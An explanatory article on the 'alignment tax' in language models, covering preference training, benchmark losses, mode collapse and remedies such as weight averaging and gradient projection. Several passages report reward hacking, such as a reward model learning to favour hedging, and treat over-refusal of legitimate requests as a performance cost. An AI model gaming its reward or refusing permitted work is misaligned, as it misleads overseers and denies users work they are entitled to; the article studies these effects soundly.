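# The alignment tax: what preference optimisation costs in capability and diversity, and whether the cost can be avoided

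## Preference training and the meaning of "alignment tax"

An alignment tax is what an AI system loses when its developers train it to behave as people want. The two main losses in language models are worse performance on tasks the model handled before, such as translation, and less variety in its answers to the same question. Researchers have found both after training on human preferences, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

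The loss of variety is easiest to see with a prompt that has many good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Tell me a joke about coffee". Five separate requests produce the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. When one prompt asks for five jokes, each with its probability, the output includes a latte that goes to therapy and a cold brew on a gap year. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. A mode is a response, or a group of similar responses, with high probability, and a collapsed model concentrates on one or a few modes although other good responses exist.

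### How preference training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can write a joke about coffee, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of the time, for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it returned three more story prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

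Their remedy was a series of models called InstructGPT, trained with the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

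To turn those pairs into a number that a computer can maximise, developers assume a simple model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. A second neural network, the reward model, reads a prompt and a response and outputs r. It is trained to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations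 averaged zero. The formula also gives each response a single reward, regardless of who is judging. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and when they disagreed, the reward model could not record who preferred which response.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself, now called the policy (π), to score highly on the reward model. They do not let it chase the score freely. A reward model is a fallible imitation of the raters, and a policy under enough pressure will find responses that it overrates. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a fixed earlier model, the reference model (πref), which is usually the SFT model:

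maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ πref(·|x))

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy, and E is the average over both. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case, it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability.

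Suppose only two coffee jokes exist, and the reference model produces each half the time. A policy that produces joke A 90% of the time and joke B 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and one that never produces joke B has a divergence of only 0.69. Swapping the two distributions in the 90/10 case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so their order matters.

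The weight β sets how many reward points are subtracted per unit of divergence, so when β is small, a slight preference can justify a large shift in what the model writes. At β = 1, moving from an even split to 90/10 incurs a penalty of 0.37 points. The move is worthwhile only if joke A's reward exceeds the other joke's by about 0.92, which under Bradley–Terry means that raters choose joke A about 72% of the time. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.09 is enough, and raters need to choose joke A only 52% of the time.

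Two later methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against those of the reference model. Its loss function is derived from the same objective, with β in the same role, so in theory DPO and RLHF have the same optimal model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers, for example by running tests on code. The reward then doesn't depend on human preferences, and the method only works for tasks whose answers can be checked this way.

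### Where the term comes from

The phrase "alignment tax" first referred to the extra effort of building future AI systems safely, and was only later applied to benchmark scores. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that an aligned advanced AI would take longer to build because it would need extra code and testing, and its developers could not use some of the fastest methods. The delay he considered was at least 50% or two years, whichever is less, compared with a project that has the same ideas and computing power but cuts every corner.

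Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk given in San Francisco on 29 August 2019 by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-authored the InstructGPT paper. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap between an AI that is competent and an AI that is robustly trying to do what its user wants. Rohin Shah, commenting on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, called it "extra technical cost for safety".

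This broad sense is still in use. *Alignment Tax*, an entry by markovial on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, counts developer time, extra compute and reduced performance as part of the tax. It places every case between "No Tax", where a system loses no performance by being aligned, and "Max Tax", where it loses all performance and alignment becomes useless in practice. Christiano's two responses, persuading companies and governments to accept the tax or doing research to lower it, fit this scale.

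In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether aligned models are weaker than raw ones. They ran the same tests on the same models with and without an alignment intervention. The intervention was a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, placed before each input, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it caused a small loss that varied little with model size. The paper reports these mixed results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". A prompt is a mild intervention that leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still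 reduce capability.

InstructGPT's training did change the model's parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" for the drop from GPT-3's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. Like Christiano, they worried about incentives, because a tax gives people a reason to prefer an unaligned model that is better at the task they care about. But the term's meaning had narrowed from everything given up for safety to a difference between two test scores.

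More recently, the term has expanded again to include loss of variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of why models keep reusing the same character names, discusses mode collapse under the heading of the alignment tax. This extension is reasonable because a writer who wants ten different story openings and gets the same one ten times has lost variety that the pretrained model could supply, even if benchmark scores have not changed.

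### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divided the broad sense of "alignment tax" into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a loss of performance relative to an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, raters' pay and computing. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same division, into performance, cost and date.

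The development cost and delay from alignment can be modest. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that most of this cost did not depend on the model's size. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the two training runs for the largest model used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The pipeline took about nine months the first time, and Leike thought three months would be enough once the code and data existed.

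Only the performance tax is a property of the finished model, and it is the sense that "alignment tax" has from here on, with lost variety counted as a kind of lost performance. Leike also proposed a way to price it. If an aligned model needs T% more computing at the time of use to match the unaligned model on some task, the tax on that task is T%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one therefore carries a 100% tax. (Leike's second example, four answers on a tenth of tasks, comes out at 40% in the post. Counting only the extra answers, as the first example does, gives 30%.)

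Leike's percentage is attractive because it expresses a drop in test score as the extra sampling needed to recover it, and it works when more attempts produce better answers. A model that tells the same coffee joke every time gains nothing from a second attempt. Losing variety can therefore increase the sampling needed to recover lost capability. If every extra sample is a copy, no amount of sampling is enough, and the percentage has no finite value.

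The tax can also be negative. Leike points out that fine-tuning sometimes raises benchmark scores, and that a pretrained model is much harder to use than an aligned one for most purposes. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* therefore criticises the Alignment Forum's scale for treating "No Tax" as the best possible outcome.

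### Four things that look alike

A model has lost capability when it does a task worse than before, even with a suitable prompt. When a model loses output diversity, each answer may be as good as before, so the loss is visible only when someone compares many answers. Over-refusal means that a model declines legitimate requests that it could fulfil. Reward hacking occurs when the reward model's score rises without a matching improvement in the qualities raters wanted.

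Tests can easily confuse over-refusal with lost capability, because many benchmarks would mark a refusal as a wrong answer. Leike counts refusals of legitimate uses as a performance tax, which is right from the customer's point of view, since the work does not get done. But the two problems need different fixes, because a developer can loosen a refusal policy without teaching the model anything, whereas restoring a lost skill takes more training.

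A model can similarly lose diversity without losing capability. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked to name a US state answered California 95% of the time and Texas for nearly all the rest. But when they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities attached, the answers closely followed the frequency of state names in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12, so knowledge of the other states had survived. The distinction between diversity and capability is not perfectly sharp, because a user may need a model to choose at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes an example of feedback to a model that failed at such a task, producing the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the distribution the task called for.

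Reward hacking can reduce diversity when the policy keeps repeating one formula that the reward model scores too highly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) associates very low diversity with "repetitive, reward-hacked responses". But repetition alone is weak evidence of hacking. Raters may like the coffee joke best, in which case the reward model is accurate and diversity falls because training strongly amplifies a small preference.

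Reward hacking can also look like lost capability. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit comes partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and that the reward model then learned to favour hedging. On a physics test the answer would count as a failure of knowledge, though the more likely cause is that training rewarded sounding careful.

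### Compared with which model?

The size of the alignment tax depends on which model is the baseline. For example, if a model scored 70 after pretraining, 62 after SFT and 64 after RLHF, the tax would be six points relative to the pretrained model, and there would be a gain of two points relative to the SFT model. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of the whole conversion into an assistant, while the second measures the effect of preference optimisation alone.

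Leike's definition and the InstructGPT regressions both use the pretrained model as the baseline. But InstructGPT's KL penalty measures distance from the SFT model, so it does not penalise the policy for abilities or variety lost during SFT.

The pretrained model has another weakness as a baseline for diversity, as the frog story shows. Its three extra story prompts are varied, but they don't provide the requested story. Some of the variety lost in training consists of such failures to answer, and removing them lowers a diversity score that ignores quality. The SFT model is a fairer baseline because it usually answers the question, but comparing against it leaves out any effect SFT itself had on diversity.

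Researchers disagree about how much SFT reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding by Liu that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing other work, say that SFT narrows a model's output before preference training begins, through overfitting to the SFT examples and through rigid chat templates. If Liu is right, the choice between the two baselines hardly matters for diversity, but a study that starts from the SFT model will understate the tax if SFT also reduces diversity.

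## Losses of capability after preference training, and ways to limit them

### Early results

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 after each stage of its conversion into InstructGPT, so their results show which stages caused losses. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in every prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension and use the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. BLEU measures a translation's similarity to a human translation. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and RTE tests whether it can tell if a statement follows from a passage.

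| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

On SQuAD, DROP and translation, reinforcement learning lowered scores more than supervised fine-tuning did. RTE scores rose, so even this classic case of an alignment tax is not uniform across tasks. The largest model also lost the most. Its SQuAD score fell by 17.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and it also lost more than the smaller model on DROP and translation. The last column shows a remedy that the released InstructGPT models include.

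A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that large models showed no alignment tax. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, commonsense and word prediction. The small models got worse, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained no examples and scored the same as before when it contained some. RLHF also made large code models better at programming, although the feedback data contained very little code.

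The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Five of the seven tests in Bai and colleagues' average are multiple choice, whereas InstructGPT lost most on tests that required a written answer. But both studies used HellaSwag, and on it the largest GPT-3 model got worse while Anthropic's large models improved. Bai and colleagues also mention that their training data may have suited their small models badly, because they collected the feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and the data therefore resembled what a large model would write.

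In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked capability losses during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on shared chatbot conversations, then aligned it by rejection sampling. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt and then trains on the ones that a reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while commonsense scores rose at first and fell later. Lin and colleagues measured these losses against the fine-tuned model, so none of them come from SFT. The size of the tax also depends on how much reward the developer wants, so any single figure for it seems arbitrary.

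### Newer models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and several groups have found that safety training makes them less capable. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reasoning training had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

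Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. It cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but average accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model learned to reason. SafeChain, which includes long reasoning before each safe answer, lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points but left harmful answers at 30.8%.

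On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4% without making the model safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain reduced accuracy by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was smaller because SafeChain's text also came from a DeepSeek model and so already resembled the model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off, so DirectRefusal's short reasoning may not explain its large loss of capability.

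All of this training was supervised fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about preference optimisation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested both. They gave two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an extra round of safety training on 10,000 examples. DPO reduced Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 67.3 to 41.2, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.1 to 66.2. Qwen lost 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.1 on MMLU after the same procedure. Its safety also improved less. On StrongReject, which tests resistance to harmful requests, Qwen rose from 44.8 to 63.6, while Llama rose from 56.6 to 97.7. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model whose alignment improved more also lost more capability.

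In the same study, larger models seemed to lose less capability under some kinds of training but not others. DPO lowered IFEval scores by 6.5 points in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, by 2.2 points at 3 billion and by 1.1 at 7 billion. After SFT, the losses were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, so they did not shrink steadily with size.

It is hard to establish whether the strongest models of late 2026 still have an alignment tax on standard benchmarks, because developers of closed models seldom release the version from before preference training that is needed for comparison. The public evidence for a tax comes mainly from open models of at most 32 billion parameters, to which researchers added safety training after the developer had finished. This evidence shows that a tax is easy to produce, but not that the models released by leading laboratories have one, since those laboratories can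 mix safety data with the rest of the training data and retrain until the scores recover.

Unchanged benchmark scores would not prove that preference training had caused no loss of capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to distinguish them well. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A saturated benchmark could miss a real loss, and a one-point difference reported without either kind of statistical check might be noise.

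### Forgetting and suppression

A lower score can mean that training has damaged the skill (forgetting), or that the model still has the skill but no longer uses it when prompted in the usual way (suppression). Suppression is the milder problem, since a better prompt may undo it.

The simplest way to test whether a model still has a skill is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. If the score returns to its old level, the skill was still there. Ouyang and colleagues ran their benchmarks with and without examples. On DROP without examples, SFT lowered GPT-3's score from 27.5 to 15.8. With examples, the same fine-tuned model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it had not lost the skill. On translation, RLHF without the pretraining mix lowered the score by 14.8 points without examples and 13.4 with them, so the examples recovered almost none of the loss.

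Part of the apparent loss on DROP may come from answer style. One of its questions asks which age group in a town had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". If a chat model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44," the reply is correct, but only three of its twelve words match the expected answer, so its F1 score by a plain count of words is 0.4. A few examples in the prompt show the model that it should answer with a bare phrase.

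Bai and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured gender bias by asking models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the models without RLHF to use a gendered word, so the measurement was mostly noise. They warn that rigid test formats can fall outside the narrower range of text that an RLHF model writes.

In their main result, RLHF raised large models' scores when the prompt contained no examples and left them unchanged when it did. The most likely explanation is that the pretrained model already had the skill but needed examples to show it, and RLHF removed that need. If so, RLHF made the model more useful to customers without adding a new ability. The programming results support this, because prompting the code model with a couple of code examples, without RLHF, worked slightly better than RLHF did.

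When examples fail to restore a score, the conclusion is less secure because the model may have kept the skill but become worse at learning from examples. A stronger test is to retrain the model briefly on the lost task and compare it with a model that never had the skill. If the first model learns much faster, a good part of the skill must have survived. None of the studies above ran this test, so their claims of forgetting, including for translation, are still partly assumptions.

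### Replaying old data and penalising distance

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared several remedies under the same conditions, and their results for Llama show how much each one reduces safety. They trained the model with SFT and then DPO. WildChat is another safety test, and higher is better in every column.

| Training | IFEval | MMLU | StrongReject | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 67.3 | 71.1 | 56.6 | 15.8 |
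| Safety training, no remedy | 43.3 | 69.0 | 99.9 | 59.4 |
| With general data mixed in | 59.2 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 17.6 |
| With weight averaging | 62.1 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 36.0 |
| With low-rank updates | 16.8 | 61.2 | 99.9 | 80.8 |
| With gradient projection | 57.7 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 45.8 |

The oldest remedy is to keep training on old data. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text:

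γ · E[log π(x)], with x drawn from the pretraining data

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a weight γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and a weight of 27.8 worked acceptably at all three model sizes. When the largest model was given examples in the prompt, the mix recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and most of the loss in translation.

The mix barely changed raters' preferences, so Ouyang and colleagues could describe RLHF as a low-tax technique. But it made the smallest model less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of that model's answers that were both true and informative fell from 52% to 29% with the standard prompt, and it also fell with the two other prompts. The largest model's share rose or fell depending on the prompt. The mix also doubled training time.

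A stronger KL penalty seems simpler but gives less protection. Ouyang and colleagues raised its weight β to 2.0, a hundred times their default, and penalised divergence from the original GPT-3. Scores on DROP and SQuAD still did not fully recover, and reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. If customers rarely ask for French translations, a policy can lose the ability to translate with almost no increase in the penalty. Lin and colleagues likewise found that a larger KL penalty prevented only part of the forgetting, and that it sacrificed more reward than weight averaging for the same reduction in forgetting.

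Replaying pretraining text covers only a small part of the original data. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but this was still only about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in OpenLLaMA's pretraining set. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense and translation. Most outside developers can't use replay because few companies publish their pretraining data.

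Sun, Zhang and colleagues substituted 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general instructions. Replaying these examples restored two-thirds of the lost IFEval score, but it also undid most of the alignment, returning the WildChat score almost to its level before any safety training.

### Low-rank updates and averaged weights

A developer can also restrict how the weights change instead of adding data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers hope that such a small update will disturb the model's existing capabilities less.

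LoRA does not reliably protect capability. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced both the tax and the reward. In the table, low-rank updates made Llama very safe, but its IFEval score fell to 16.8, far below the result of ordinary training. Limiting the rank of an update doesn't limit its size, and a large step in a few directions can do a lot of harm. After DPO alone, LoRA preserved more capability than full training did (59.0 on IFEval, against 41.2) but lost about ten points on StrongReject.

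Weight averaging needs no change to training at all. The developer keeps the model from before RLHF, with weights θ₀, and the one from after it, with weights θ, and forms a mixture:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, averaging them with a share of α = 0.2 for the later value gives 0.52. A developer can try many values of α without more training. Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, LoRA and distillation from the pre-RLHF model. Every method preserved some capability but reduced reward. Averaging gave nearly the best trade-off throughout.

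Averaging the weights of two good networks is not guaranteed to produce another good network, so it is surprising that this works. Lin and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which each network relies on a set of features, and each feature sometimes fails. Two networks that solve similar tasks with different features make different mistakes, and the average can use both sets of features. The benefit should be greatest where the tasks have most in common, which they expected to be the early layers, where a network represents words more than tasks. To test this, they averaged only layers 1 to 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers and kept the RLHF weights in the rest, which raised both the reward and the benchmark scores.

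That result led to a layer-wise version, heterogeneous model averaging. It divides the network into K blocks, by default three, and gives each its own ratio:

θ_avg[k] = (1 − α_k) · θ₀[k] + α_k · θ[k], where the α_k average to α

Fixing the average ratio keeps the overall amount of RLHF the same while the method searches for the split across blocks that gives the highest reward. In practice, it samples responses from the RLHF model and picks the ratios that make those responses most probable. With six or nine blocks, reward rose but reading comprehension dropped, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

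Layer-wise averaging slightly improved both the capability scores and the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report no loss of alignment at that setting. As they write the formula, that keeps only a fifth of the change made by RLHF, which is difficult to reconcile with their finding that averaging lowers reward. In the safety results, averaging restored most of Llama's lost IFEval score, but StrongReject fell from 99.9 to 83.3 and WildChat from 59.4 to 36.0. A somewhat less helpful style may be acceptable in exchange for better translation, but a partial return to answering harmful requests is harder to justify.

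### Gradient projection

Gradient projection tries to prevent only the part of each weight change that harms capability, whereas averaging undoes good and bad changes together. During training, the gradient of the safety loss gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. A second gradient, computed on general tasks, gives the direction that affects existing capabilities. Suppose a model has two weights, the safety gradient is (−3, 4), and the capability gradient is (1, 0). A step along the safety gradient would reduce capability through the first weight. Removing that component leaves (0, 4), which still improves safety and, for a small enough step, leaves capability unchanged.

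Sun, Zhang and colleagues do this with several capability gradients at once:

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the safety gradient, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the capability gradients. The researchers computed these vectors from 100–200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers, and recomputed them every few steps. Without this updating, the protected directions became outdated, and the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was no better than with ordinary DPO. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

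For Llama, projection recovered about 14 of the 24 points lost on IFEval, but it lowered StrongReject by 5 points and WildChat by 14 compared with training without projection. The trade-off was better for Qwen. Projection brought IFEval back up from 51.9 to 64.0 and left safety almost unchanged, although it lowered MMLU by 1.5 points.

The individual scores support a real benefit from projection, but a smaller one than the paper's headline averages suggest. The paper reports that projection increased the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. These figures average the percentage changes in ten scores, including SimpleQA, where the models get almost everything wrong. Projection raised Llama's SimpleQA score from 0.28 to 3.28, which is a very large relative improvement because the original model scored only 1.90. SimpleQA accounts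 for more than the whole increase in the average on Llama and about 7.5 points of the increase on Qwen.

Projection protects only the capabilities that the developer chose to measure. When the reference examples covered only helpfulness, most of the loss on SimpleQA remained. The guarantee also applies only to the immediate effect of a small step, and training takes many steps.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply a one-sided version to reasoning models. They correct the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient:

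g̃ₛ = gₛ − [min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²] · gᵣ

If the two-weight safety gradient were (3, 4), its product with (1, 0) would be positive, and the method would leave the gradient unchanged because the step helps both goals. The two-sided rule would discard that benefit. They report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, a much larger scale than in the other studies of remedies. But their method trains on mathematics and code alongside safety, so a model can match its old reasoning score and still reason less well than it would have with the same mathematics and code training but no safety training.

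### Learning from the model's own answers

The source of the training text may matter as much as any correction to the updates. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just written. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved considerably more of the old abilities, both in language models and in models that control robots. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the new and original models, measured on the new task.

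A small example shows why reinforcement learning and supervised training differ. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in prose 45% of the time, correctly in a table 5% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer tends to remove the wrong answers and keep the proportions of the rest, which gives 90% prose and 10% tables, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. Supervised training on only the correct answers in tables produces an equally accurate model at a divergence of 3.0. Many policies solve the task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the original model. The same idea would explain why training on SafeChain's DeepSeek-written text reduced the DeepSeek model's capability so little.

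InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage did more damage than its SFT stage, which seems to contradict this. But *RL's Razor* compares the methods at equal success on the new task, whereas InstructGPT's reinforcement learning went well beyond what SFT had achieved. Its reward was also open-ended. When reward depends only on correctness, it can't rise once an answer is correct, but a reward model can always score a slightly different response higher, so training can keep changing the policy. Lin and colleagues trained a model on its own best responses, and it still forgot more as its reward rose.

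The method does not reduce alignment at equal performance, but it can only reinforce behaviour the model already sometimes shows. A model that never refuses harmful requests produces no refusals to reward, which is one reason developers usually start with some supervised examples. SAVeR² also starts with a supervised stage, which teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful.

### Can the tax be negative?

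Some definitions rule out a negative tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and SAVeR² uses a formula that records any improvement as zero. Bai and colleagues' large models are a counterexample to "inevitably", and the post *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on them to argue that alignment techniques can make a system more capable as well as safer, and that RLHF already does. GPT-4 is far more useful than its pretrained base model, and companies with little interest in safety have adopted RLHF because they would fall behind without it. If alignment techniques in general gave companies this advantage, competition would spread safe methods without persuasion or regulation.

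The post's critics answer that RLHF raters reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the gain in capability could come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. One commenter suggests training a model on helpfulness alone, and expects it to be at least as capable as one that must also refuse. On this view, harmlessness still carries a tax, but the larger benefit from helpfulness hides it. The post's reply is that refusals are a small part of what separates GPT-4 from its pretrained version. That is true, but it concerns the size of the benefit and doesn't answer the objection.

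There is evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained only on helpfulness judged harmlessness much worse than chance, and vice versa. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This supports the critics' claim that there is a tax, but also the optimists' claim that it shrinks as models grow.

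Another objection is that a laboratory that spends a million dollars on alignment and gets a slightly better model has still paid a tax if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. The authors accept this and claim only that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. A third commenter points out that even if alignment work makes models more useful on average, a safe advanced AI could remain harder to build than a dangerous one, which was the original worry behind the term "alignment tax".

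Later evidence gives less support to the post's other main example, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor. The post cites o1 as a sign that training a model's reasoning improves safety and capability together. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training without safety data made each of the three models more harmful than the model it came from. Better reasoning may help a model apply safety rules it has already learned, but it does not teach the model those rules.

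## How output diversity is measured and how much is lost

Researchers measure a loss of diversity by sampling many responses from a model and calculating how much the responses differ. The measured loss depends a great deal on what counts as a difference.

### What the measures count

Suppose a model receives the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" five times and responds:

- Time is a river that never flows backwards.
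- Hours slip past us like water running downstream.
- We drift along on the current of passing days.
- Every moment joins a stream heading out to sea.
- Our minutes pour steadily towards some distant ocean.

The simplest measure of diversity is *distinct n-grams*, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. It gives the five responses a nearly perfect score, even though they all compare time to moving water. Of their 42 words, 41 (98%) are different, because only "a" appears twice, and all 37 two-word sequences are different. The score falls as responses get longer, because common words recur, so many studies correct it for length.

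*Embedding distance* comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar content get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity of all pairs. If every pair of river metaphors had a similarity of 0.9, their diversity would be 0.1.

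Two responses to the same prompt can score as similar even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a length and a tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70–0.72. The median for responses to unrelated prompts was about 0.11. A similarity of 0.8, which looks close to duplication, is therefore only slightly above the usual level for different ideas.

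The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different responses. Friedman and Dieng, who introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), took the idea of an effective number from ecology, where it describes how many species a habitat has once rare ones count for less. For n responses, a researcher fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, divides it by n, and finds its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1:

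Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

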